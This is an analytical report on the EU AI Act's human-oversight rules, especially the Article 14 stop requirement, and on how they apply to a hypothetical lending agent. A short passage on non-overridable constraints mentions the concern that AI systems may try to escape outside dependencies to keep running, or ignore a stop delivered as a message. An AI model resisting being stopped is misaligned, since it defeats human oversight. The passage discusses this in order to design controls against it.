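# The stop button and human oversight in the EU AI Act: how duties are split between provider and deployer, and what this means for AI agents

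## The Act's roles, its high-risk rules and the parts of an AI agent

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, imposes disclosure duties in some other cases, such as deepfakes, and leaves most remaining AI systems alone. In July 2026 lawmakers amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or simply the Omnibus.

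Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes having some means of stopping it. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through other software. Often several companies each make part of it. Who must design the means of stopping the agent, and who must be there to use it, depends on each company's role under the Act and on whether the agent is a high-risk system.

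### Roles under a product-safety law

The Act is a product-safety law, like the EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices listed in its Annex I. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its maker checks it against the Act's requirements (the conformity assessment), writes technical documentation and puts a CE marking on it. Once it is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can order corrections or a withdrawal.

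Under Article 8, a high-risk AI system must comply with the Act's requirements regardless of who wrote each part. A company's duties depend on its role in relation to that system, so they cannot be determined without naming the system. A bank, for example, may be the deployer of a recruitment tool it bought and the provider of a scoring tool it built, and it has different duties for each.

Article 3 contains the definitions. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the four that matter most here. They appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the full amended Act.

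A **provider** is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or for free. A company that hires a contractor to write all the code and sells the result under its own brand is therefore the provider. "Putting into service" covers both supplying a system to a deployer for first use and starting to use one's own, so a bank that builds a system for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

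A **deployer** is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The deployer is normally an organisation, and its employees use the system on its behalf.

The **intended purpose** is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of that use, as the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The **instructions for use** are the information the provider gives the deployer, above all about the intended purpose and how to use the system properly. The provider has a good deal of power over the intended purpose because it writes the documents that define it. But the sales material counts too, so a firm does not exclude hiring from the intended purpose by ruling it out in the instructions if its website shows a recruiter using the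 system to rank candidates.

Article 14 applies to AI systems, and a model on its own is not an AI system. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. Article 3 also calls the company that releases such a model a "provider", but Chapter V sets out separate duties for model providers. In this report, "provider" alone means the provider of a system.

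### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The Annex I route covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. For some Annex I products (cars, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery), the Act leaves the detailed requirements to sector rules, so Article 14 does not apply directly to AI systems in those products.

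The Annex III route matters more for software agents. Annex III names eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and lists particular uses within each. Examples are:

- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (point 4(a));
- evaluating, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential benefits (point 5(a));
- evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (point 5(b)).

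A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, unless the one exemption applies. The list is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can add to it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), put out for consultation in May 2026.

Human involvement does not take a system out of Annex III. A lender cannot argue that its scoring system falls outside the annex because a loan officer signs every decision. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the Act demands human oversight of a system because it is high-risk. A highly autonomous agent with an unlisted purpose stays outside Annex III unless the Commission adds that use. Article 7 requires the Commission to weigh, before adding a use, how autonomously that kind of system acts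 and whether a person can override it.

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile natural persons.

Most agents are therefore not high-risk, though this is inferred from the list rather than counted. The nearest official statement, on the European Commission's overview page, is that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, but it concerns AI systems in general. An agent that writes code, books travel, chases a late parcel or reconciles invoices has no purpose on the list, so Article 14 does not apply to it, however much damage it could do with access to a company's payments. Many of these agents will still have a stop button because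 customers want one.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples and marketing suggest otherwise. On this view, a general office agent advertised for "any task", with no mention of hiring or credit, could be high-risk even if its provider never considered either use.

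That reading stretches the definition somewhat. Article 3 ties the intended purpose to what the provider has specified. The draft says that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose, but then uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended when its description is vague. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by describing nothing in particular. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. For now, a company that sells a general-purpose agent and does not want to meet the high-risk requirements has good reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its material.

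### When the rules apply

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Under the original Act they would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier date, and postponed both:

- Annex III systems: **2 December 2027**
- systems embedded in Annex I products: **2 August 2028**

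In recital 40, the European Union's legislators attribute the postponement mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements (including Article 14) and the duties of providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2025 as the start date for the duties of model companies and August 2026 for the transparency rules, and the postponement changed neither date.

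Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, so a bank that uses an old system without such changes is exempt, as is the firm that sold it. The provision used to set a fixed date of 2 August 2026, which the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still repeat. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy refers instead to the date in Article 113 on which Chapter III begins to apply. Article 113 has more than one date for that chapter. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, uses 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which is the sensible reading.

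The exemption also covers units sold later, because under recital 39 of the Omnibus it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. A firm that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring system in November 2027 may go on selling the same type and model in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

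The exemption may not last long for agents. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model, and a new model, or a new tool that lets the agent move money, looks like a significant design change on any ordinary reading. But neither Article 111 nor the recital contains a test for significance, so a vendor could argue that such a change isn't significant.

### The layers of an agent

The Act has no category for AI agents and no terms for their parts. Dividing an agent into four layers is enough to trace how a stop passes through it.

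The **model** takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. To send an email or query a database, it must produce a request in a fixed format for other software to carry out.

The **orchestration layer** is the software around the model that runs it in a loop. It gives the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far, then reads the model's output. If the output is a request for a tool, the orchestration layer calls the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or a set limit is reached. The orchestration layer can also start sub-agents, which are further loops of the same kind that work on part of the task. It keeps a record, called the state, of which steps are done and which are pending.

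**Tools** are the outside functions the agent can call. Some, such as database queries, only read data. Others, such as those that make payments or send emails, change something in the world, and these make stopping difficult. Another company may well run the tool on its own servers.

The **user interface** is what the deployer's staff see and use. A stop button is part of this layer, but everything it has to stop runs in the other layers.

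Annex IV is the part of the Act closest to this picture. It sets out what the provider's technical documentation must contain. The provider must explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other", which pre-trained systems and tools from third parties it used and how it integrated them, and what the user interface looks like. It must also describe how the system interacts with hardware or software that is not part of it. This last requirement depends on where the system ends, which is not obvious for an agent. A credit register that the agent queries over the internet could be a component of the system or something external that the system interacts with.

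### The lending agent

Consider an invented agent that assesses the creditworthiness of consumers who apply for a loan. Four companies have a hand in it:

- The **model company** trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it.
- The **platform company** supplies the orchestration layer, which it also sells to customers in quite different lines of business.
- The **software firm** assembles the agent. It chooses the model, configures the orchestration layer, connects the tools, builds the user interface and sells the result under its own name for assessing consumer loans.
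- The **bank** buys the agent, and its loan officers use it on real applications.

Article 3, read literally, makes the software firm the provider and the bank the deployer, at least as long as nobody rebrands or substantially alters the agent. The model company and the platform company supply parts.

This agent is clearly high-risk. Point 5(b) of Annex III expressly covers it, and the point's only exception is for detecting financial fraud. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply because automatically evaluating a person's finances from personal data is profiling. If the firm had built the agent only to assess companies, it would fall outside point 5(b) on the European Commission's reading, even if it checked the owner who personally backs the company's loan.

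Splitting the agent into separate modules for reading payslips, calculating a score and drafting the recommendation would not help either. The draft guidelines classify several AI systems that together influence an individual decision as a single system, and they expressly extend this to agentic systems that work through linked actions. If the software firm first sells the agent in early 2028, the Annex III date will have passed, and Article 111 will give neither the firm nor the bank any relief.

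## What the stop requirement demands

Article 14(4) lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. Overseers are the people to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. Under points (a) to (c), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output) and interpret the output correctly. Under point (d) they must be able to reject the output, and under point (e) to stop the system. The Omnibus did not change any of the five, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows.

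### The wording of point (e)

Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

Intervening is the broader power. A loan officer can intervene in the lending agent's work by taking one application away from it, or by blocking the tool that sends letters while the rest of its work continues. Interrupting the agent means stopping it altogether. The "or" is better read as giving the overseer a choice between the two than as letting the provider build only one. The sentence describes what a person must be able to do, and a person can choose between intervening and interrupting only if both are available. Recital 73, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains Article 14, supports this reading. It mentions intervening "to avoid negative consequences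 or risks" and, separately, stopping a system that does not perform as intended. A recital guides the reading of an article but creates no duties of its own.

The stop can be a typed command or a short sequence of steps instead of a button. In its non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets point (e) as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. The overseers themselves must be able to stop the system, so emailing the software firm and waiting for its engineers to suspend the account is hard to count as a "similar" procedure. The firm's servers may carry out the stop, as long as the loan officer can trigger it.

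The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 required a stop button or similar procedure but did not mention a "safe state". Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the phrase to the European Parliament's version of June 2023, and the final text kept it. They consider the addition useful because an abrupt shutdown can be dangerous. For example, switching off a system that monitors vital signs during an operation could kill the patient.

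Parliament also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the acknowledged state of the art. The negotiators dropped it. Griesel and Matschak find the deletion hard to understand, given cases like the operating theatre, and report no reason for it. Perhaps the exception had become unnecessary, since the requirement to halt in a safe state already rules out a halt that endangers the patient. The exception would also have let providers easily avoid the stop requirement, because almost any interruption harms performance in some sense.

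### Rejecting an output and stopping the system

Point (d) lets overseers decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Point (e) concerns the process that produces the output rather than the output itself, although AESIA treats it as a further specification of point (d) and both protect a person's final say.

Suppose the lending agent wrongly recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer can disregard the recommendation, override it by approving the loan or, if the refusal has already gone out, reverse it by making an offer. None of these actions prevents the agent from processing the next sixty applications with the same fault. Stopping the agent does, but the refusals already issued stand until someone reverses them. An overseer with a faulty agent will usually need to stop it first and then review its earlier outputs.

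For a system that only advises, point (d) provides nearly all the useful control. A credit score has no effect if the loan officer ignores it, and a calculation that takes half a second leaves little to interrupt. An agent's output, however, is often an action, such as sending a letter. By the time anyone sees it, the letter has gone, and reversing it means taking a second action to make up for the first, if that is possible at all. Point (e) therefore matters most for agents, although its wording is the same for every high-risk system.

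### How far proportionality stretches the duty

Article 14(4) requires that overseers have these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Griesel and Matschak note that the Act explains none of these terms.

Parliament wanted a proportionality test in Article 14(1), which contains the basic duty, but the final text has it only in paragraphs 3 and 4. Article 14(1) therefore requires without qualification that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Proportionality affects which measures a provider needs and how elaborate they must be, but it does not excuse a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

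Within that limit, the test can lower the duty considerably. For the half-second scoring tool, point (e) may require only a means of switching off access. The test can also raise the duty. An agent that works unattended for hours, starts sub-agents and writes to the bank's records is highly autonomous, and Griesel and Matschak expect the demands on oversight to rise with automation. They add that the starting level is already high because every system under Article 14 is high-risk. To leave out the stop altogether, a provider would have to show that overseers can keep the risks down without one, and I would be surprised if that argument succeeded for an agent that acts through tools.

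The Act does not contain a scale of autonomy. Griesel and Matschak describe a draft ISO/IEC standard that grades automation, from none to a system that can change its own goals without outside control, and they think companies will probably use it. But a grade does not determine how quickly a system must stop or where its stop button should be.

### Speed, place and reach

Article 14 requires that a person can stop the system. It sets no time within which the system must halt, no place from which the overseer must be able to give the command, and no rule on how much has to stop. The Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, is far more specific:

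- An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks".
- Its controls must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, and each workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions.
- Where machines work together, the stop must also reach "all related equipment, if its continued operation may be dangerous".
- The stop control has priority over the start controls, and releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine.

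Regulators have read such rules strictly. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014), written under the older Machinery Directive, discusses the flap stop, a yellow flap with a red mushroom button that looks like an emergency stop but presses the ordinary stop button underneath. The device fails the requirement to be available at all times, because the flap can stay open and the red button then presses nothing. A stop button on a screen has a similar weakness, since it works only if another component acts on its request.

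The question of how far a stop should reach predates Article 14. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI included a trial checklist in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the relevant part. One item is whether the stop procedure will "abort the process entirely, in part, or delegate control to a human". Article 14 permits any of these. For the lending agent, a full abort freezes every application, a partial abort might block letters while the agent keeps collecting documents, and a handover leaves the loan officer with a half-finished file.

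With so little to measure, a compliance check can end up testing only whether a button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes a stop button that lets the overseer intervene as a sample checklist item. The paper presents its items as rough examples that need refinement, and an agent whose button took ten minutes to work could pass this one. That agent should not count as compliant with Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective (paragraph 1) and to aim at preventing or minimising risks (paragraph 2). A stop that takes effect after the harm meets neither requirement, so the acceptable delay depends on how quickly the system can do damage. For example, ten minutes is too long if the lending agent sends refusals in batches every five minutes.

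### A stop the system cannot override

According to *Recital 73*, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. If an agent's stop command reaches the model only as another message, whether the agent halts depends on what the model outputs next. A control in the orchestration layer that refuses all further tool calls works regardless of the model's output, so it is a constraint in the recital's sense.

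Griesel and Matschak link the recital to the concern that some AI systems may try to escape outside dependencies to keep running. An agent might also keep running for a more ordinary reason, such as an orchestration layer that automatically retries failed steps, treats the stop as a failure and starts the agent again. The Machinery Regulation covers the equivalent fault in a machine, which must not be "prevented from stopping if the stop command has already been given".

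The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A stop button alone does not help with that decision. For example, a loan officer who cannot tell whether pressing it will lose forty half-processed applications has good reason to hesitate.

### Where "safe state" comes from

The Act does not define a safe state, and AESIA does not explain the phrase in its commentary on point (e). The term is familiar in machine safety. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive uses it for machines that can keep running despite a fault, which need a way to detect the fault so that the necessary action can "achieve or maintain a safe state". The Machinery Regulation is even closer to Article 14, because it lets a person who remotely supervises autonomous mobile machinery start it, stop it or move it to "a safe position and a safe state".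 Neither Article 14 nor Recital 73 refers to machinery, so the idea that the Act borrowed the term is an inference from the wording these two product-safety laws share.

Machine builders distinguish three stop categories, which come from the standard EN 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* and wenglor's *Stop Category* summarise them:

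- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and cuts it afterwards.
- **Category 2** is a controlled stop with the power left on.

A category 1 stop cuts the power once the machine is in a safe state, according to wenglor. The extract from the standard in JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and to override all other functions. Category 2 is unsuitable in an emergency because the machine could start moving again.

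Even so, cutting the power is not always safe. According to the European Commission's guide, some components may need power after the machine has stopped, for example to keep parts from falling, and cooling systems or dust extractors may have to keep running. Machinery law also does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, though the machine must still have a normal stop. The AI Act's negotiators dropped a very similar exception.

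### Why the idea fits software badly

A machine is usually dangerous because of its movement and stored energy. Once a saw has lost power and stopped moving, it cannot cut anyone, and the half-sawn plank on the bench is harmless.

Stopping software partway through a task can leave half-finished work in other systems. NI (2023), which makes software for test and measurement equipment, warns that aborting a program that uses outside hardware or files may leave them in an unknown state and cause errors the next time the program uses them. It recommends building in a stop that cleans up first. Microsoft offers a similar option for automated desktop tasks, in which the author places checks for a stop request at points where cleanup or rollback might be necessary. A request that arrives between two checks has to wait for the next one.

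Suppose the lending agent refuses a loan in two steps, first recording the refusal in the bank's system and then sending the applicant a letter with the reasons. If someone kills the process between the two steps, the applicant has a refusal on file that they don't know about and so cannot contest. If the bank restarts the agent without checking, the agent may process the same application twice. Article 14(2) covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and stopping a system can leave a person's rights in a worse position than letting it run.

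### What a safe state could mean

No court has interpreted point (e), which does not apply before December 2027, though the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on reaching a safe state. Point (e) can be read in at least three ways.

On the narrowest reading, a system is in a safe state once it takes no further actions. This is easy to test, but it makes the phrase redundant, because a halted system already takes no further actions. Lawmakers added "in a safe state" to a sentence that already provided for a stop button, so the phrase should mean something more. The reading also serves Article 14(2) poorly, because a smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's running examples, can endanger the patient who depends on it by doing nothing.

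A much stricter reading would require that no further harm follows the stop. This is close to the purpose of Article 14(2), but no provider could guarantee it. An in-flight action, one the agent has already sent to a tool without yet knowing the result, may complete after the stop. A wrongful refusal from an hour earlier continues to cause harm. Halting a benefits system can hurt people who are waiting for money. Article 14(2) itself requires only that oversight aim to "prevent or minimise" risks. A weaker but workable version, borrowed from the emergency-stop rules, is that the stop itself should not create additional risks.

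The third candidate is a known and recoverable condition, in which people can establish which steps are finished, not started or uncertain, and can then complete the work, undo it or restart without repeating it. The system doesn't have to erase its effects. *Allowing Interruptions*, a guide to interface design, reserves the label "Cancel" for buttons that put everything back as it was and uses "Stop" where earlier effects remain. Knowing the system's condition also helps people use point (d), since they can't reverse an output they don't know exists. But a system in this condition may not be "safe". A patient monitor could halt with complete records and be ready to restart at a click, while the patient deteriorates unnoticed.

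The Act's text and purpose best support a definition of "safe state" that combines three conditions: the system starts nothing new, people can tell where it stopped and take over, and the halt adds no risk that reasonable design could have avoided. How much the last condition demands depends on the use. In an operating theatre, it may mean that a backup or a nurse takes over the monitoring before the system halts. Pausing the lending agent for an hour seldom hurts anyone if the bank can see what is unfinished. A safe state there would mean that the agent opens no new applications and sends no more letters, every open file shows its last completed step, and the interface lists any action that was under way as unresolved until a loan officer has checked it.

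## What the provider must build in and what it may leave to the deployer

The lending agent will halt, send no more letters and show the last completed step in every open file only if the software firm has programmed it to do so and the bank has someone on duty who can trigger the halt. Article 14(3) divides oversight measures between provider and deployer in a similar way. A **built-in measure** is one the provider identifies and, "when technically feasible", builds into the system. A **deployer-implemented measure** is one the provider identifies and the deployer carries out.

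The provider must identify both the oversight measures it builds in and those the deployer's staff will carry out, and it must do so before the system goes on sale or into service, as the text on the European Commission's Article 14 page shows. The German technical association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, describes this as design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers.

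### From risks to two lists

The lists start from the risk management process that Article 9 requires the provider to run throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. The software firm might find that its agent misreads payslips in unusual formats, that one fault can repeat across hundreds of applications, and that busy loan officers will confirm refusals without opening the file.

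Article 9(5) lists the possible measures in what reads as an order of priority. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must also add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

Human oversight mostly belongs to the later steps because, under Article 14(2), it is meant in particular for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. If the software firm can fix the payslip reader, it should do that before asking loan officers to catch the reader's mistakes.

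For the risks that remain, the firm's two lists might look like this:

| Remaining risk | Built-in measure | Deployer-implemented measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a payslip | The interface shows the extracted figures beside the payslip and flags doubtful ones | A loan officer checks the flagged figures |
| A wrong refusal reaches the applicant | The orchestration layer holds each refusal letter until an officer releases it | An officer reads the file before releasing the letter |
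| One fault repeats across many files | The system raises an alert when the refusal rate jumps, and has a stop control | The bank keeps someone on duty who may use the stop |

Each of the bank's measures depends on something the firm has built. An officer can't hold back a letter that the agent sends by itself, and a person on duty can do little without an alert or a stop control. The firm's measures also depend on the bank, because an alert doesn't reduce risk if nobody watches for it.

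### Where the provider records each measure

For example, a measure requiring an officer to read the file before releasing a refusal letter must appear in two sets of documents, and the provider must then assess it.

Article 13(3)(d) requires the **instructions for use** to describe the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. A useful entry would state who at the bank should release letters, what that person should check and what happens to a letter nobody releases. The bank must follow the instructions, so it must carry out the measures the firm assigns to it there. If the firm leaves a measure out, the bank has no way of knowing that the firm was relying on it.

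Article 11 requires the provider to draw up **technical documentation** so that authorities can judge whether the system complies. Under Annex IV, this must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The firm therefore has to explain why it needs an officer to read each file and why it did not solve the problem in the software. The bank normally receives only the instructions, so it learns what it has to do but not necessarily why the firm left that to the bank.

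The last step is the **conformity assessment**. For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself under the procedure in Annex VI. It verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match what it has documented. No outside body has to approve the result, though a market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation later.

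This timing makes deployer-implemented measures hard to assess. The firm can test the hold on letters before release by running the agent and seeing whether a letter gets out, but it can't observe how loan officers will read files at a bank that isn't yet a customer. Although it could run a trial with volunteers, much of the assessment will rest on a written description.

Even with a real deployer, testing would be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts oversight with matters such as cybersecurity and output accuracy, which an assessor can measure against standards and quality thresholds. Effective human oversight is hard to test this way. A provider can therefore show much more convincingly that it has written down an oversight measure than that the measure will work.

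### What the overseer must be able to see

An overseer can use a stop control well only if the system shows when something is wrong. Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) cover this, and in practice they apply to the interface as much as to the manual.

Point (a) covers both understanding the system and monitoring it, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Written instructions can explain a limitation, for example that the firm never tested the agent on self-employment income, but monitoring requires live information. If the lending agent displays only its final recommendation, the loan officer cannot see that it queried the credit register for the wrong person or called the same tool thirty times. An overseer needs to see at least which step the agent is on, which tools it has called and what those tools returned.

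Some faults can't be seen by looking at any single file. If the refusal rate doubles overnight, a tool may have started returning empty results, even though each refusal looks reasonable by itself. To detect this, the overseer needs totals and some idea of what is normal. The software firm can usually provide both better than the bank can, because it knows how the agent performed in testing.

Point (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A score of 70 could be an estimated chance of repayment or a rank among applicants, and a loan officer who confuses the two will make bad decisions even if the system works correctly. An interpretation tool might show which facts raised or lowered the score. The word "available" suggests that the provider need not invent new methods, but the overseer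 must still have some means of interpreting the output.

An agent built on a language model can also give reasons for its recommendation, but the same model generates those reasons, and they may not describe how the agent reached the recommendation. The orchestration layer's record of tool calls and results is better evidence of what happened, although a loan officer will need it in a more readable form than a log file.

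AESIA suggests three techniques for point (c): moving from the general picture to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. In its running example of a system that allocates public aid to families, officials see how accurate the system is and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians see the same information in technical terms. A rejected family learns under what conditions its application would have succeeded. AESIA also notes that interfaces for overseeing AI systems are usually still at an early stage of development.

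Article 14(4) requires the provider to "enable" all this. The firm must make it possible for a suitably prepared loan officer to understand the agent, but choosing such an officer is the bank's duty.

### Why the provider cannot delegate everything

Read alone, Article 14(3) seems to let the provider leave all the oversight measures to the deployer, because it requires "either one or both" of two types of measure, and the deployer implements one of those types. On that reading, the software firm could sell its agent without a stop control and write in the instructions that the bank must set up its own procedure for interrupting it.

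Article 14(1) and (4) rule this out, because the system as supplied, including its interface, must make effective oversight and a stop possible. The bank could perhaps revoke the agent's access to the bank's records, but that would not halt letters queued on the firm's servers, and it could leave files half-processed. The bank can't add a control to software it did not write, though it can write a procedure for using one.

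Article 14(3)(b) covers only measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". A bank can appropriately be asked to read a file before a letter goes out, but an ordinary deployer with no access to the code can't be expected to change the orchestration layer so that it stops retrying failed steps.

The phrase "when technically feasible" is less clear. It could mean that the provider must build in every measure it feasibly can and may leave only the rest to the deployer. Or it could simply describe built-in measures, leaving the provider free to choose between the two types. The words "either one or both" support the second reading, but Article 9(5) supports the first because it requires the provider to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible. Where a measure would reduce a risk through the system's design, the two articles together come close to requiring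 the provider to build it in.

On either reading, the test is technical feasibility, so a provider cannot use cost alone as a reason not to build a measure in. If the firm cannot build a measure in, the bank cannot carry it out, and no other measure would let people oversee the agent effectively, the agent still does not meet Article 14(1) and the firm may not sell it as a high-risk system.

The text leaves open whether a provider can call something infeasible because a supplier's platform doesn't support it. Under Article 8, the system must comply regardless of who wrote each part, which suggests that a provider can't rely on a limitation it accepted by choosing that platform.

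The text does much less to prevent excessive delegation than to prevent total delegation. Suppose the firm builds the hold on letters and instructs the bank to have one officer read every file. If the agent produces 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, the officer has 72 seconds for each, yet on paper the firm has identified a sensible measure and the bank has agreed to it.

Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system. Article 14(3) adds that oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks. A provider that knows the likely volume should therefore not rely on a check that deployers can't perform at that volume. But neither article sets a number, and under internal control the provider is the first to judge whether its own assumption is realistic.

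### How AESIA divides the work

AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. It is unusually specific about which duties fall to the provider and which to the deployer.

It summarises Article 14(3) as requiring the provider to supply measures that make human monitoring easier and the deployer to implement them. This somewhat blurs the Act's distinction between measures the provider builds in and measures it leaves to the deployer. If the provider has built in a stop control, the deployer does not need to implement it, although the deployer's staff have to use it.

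The detailed guidance follows the Act more closely and often splits a single measure between the provider and the deployer. For example, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. The provider builds the mode and makes sure it works only in test environments. The deployer uses it to test its staff for automation bias and train them to avoid it.

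AESIA also lists 32 documents and assigns 20 to the provider alone, 11 to the deployer alone and one to both. The provider's documents include interface manuals and a description of the mechanism or procedure for interrupting the system.

AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who intervenes in every action, from a "human on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, because the effects on fundamental rights can be hard to undo. At both levels, it wants the system to record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did, and to have a mechanism for *immediate* deactivation. Requiring immediate deactivation goes further than the text of Article 14, which sets no time. It may even conflict with the Act if a system needs a few moments to reach a safe state, though AESIA does expect a continuity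 plan for restoring the process.

AESIA takes the view that the deployer determines the level of autonomy while the provider supplies the technical mechanisms for each level. This is more questionable, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's autonomy and the provider to identify them before the sale. AESIA's view can be reconciled with Article 14(3) if the provider designs, documents and assesses each level and then lets the deployer choose. If the software firm has assessed its lending agent only with an officer releasing every letter, the bank cannot treat automatic release as just another setting.

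The guide seems to be written for commissioned software. It addresses managers who design a system "according to the requirements of the deployer", and it calls for the deployer to write down those requirements and run acceptance tests. That suits a ministry ordering a benefits system, but it is less useful to a software firm selling one agent to forty banks, because the firm has to decide on the oversight measures before it knows most of its customers.

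### The draft European standard

A more precise account of the provider's work should come from a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them.

The draft standard on human oversight is **prEN 18229-3**, where "pr" means the standard is not yet final. Older material, including AESIA's guide and VDE's page, refers to prEN 18229-1 because a single draft was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 3 still covered both transparency and oversight when Serbia's standards institute registered it in March 2026 (ISS, 2026). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts, with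 Part 3 covering only human oversight.

DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which means providers. This fits Article 14(3), under which the provider identifies even the measures that the deployer implements.

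DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros. Its contents list is free, and the titles show which topics the drafters took up, several of which the Act leaves open:

- **"Reaction timeframe".** The clause could set the time limits that Article 14 lacks, or have each provider work out its own.
- **"Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".** This sounds like the Act's "when technically feasible", but the Act's phrase concerns building a measure into the system, while the title concerns a person intervening as events happen. Whether the clause relaxes the requirements for such systems or adds safeguards is not apparent from the title.
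- **"Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation" and "Limitations on residual risk".** These bear directly on how much a provider may delegate. They might restrict the risk that a provider can leave to its customers, or mainly require it to explain itself.
- **"Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition".** The draft has a separate clause for each, whereas the Act puts the first three together in point (d). No title contains the word "stop", and the safe-state clause takes up little more than a page at most.

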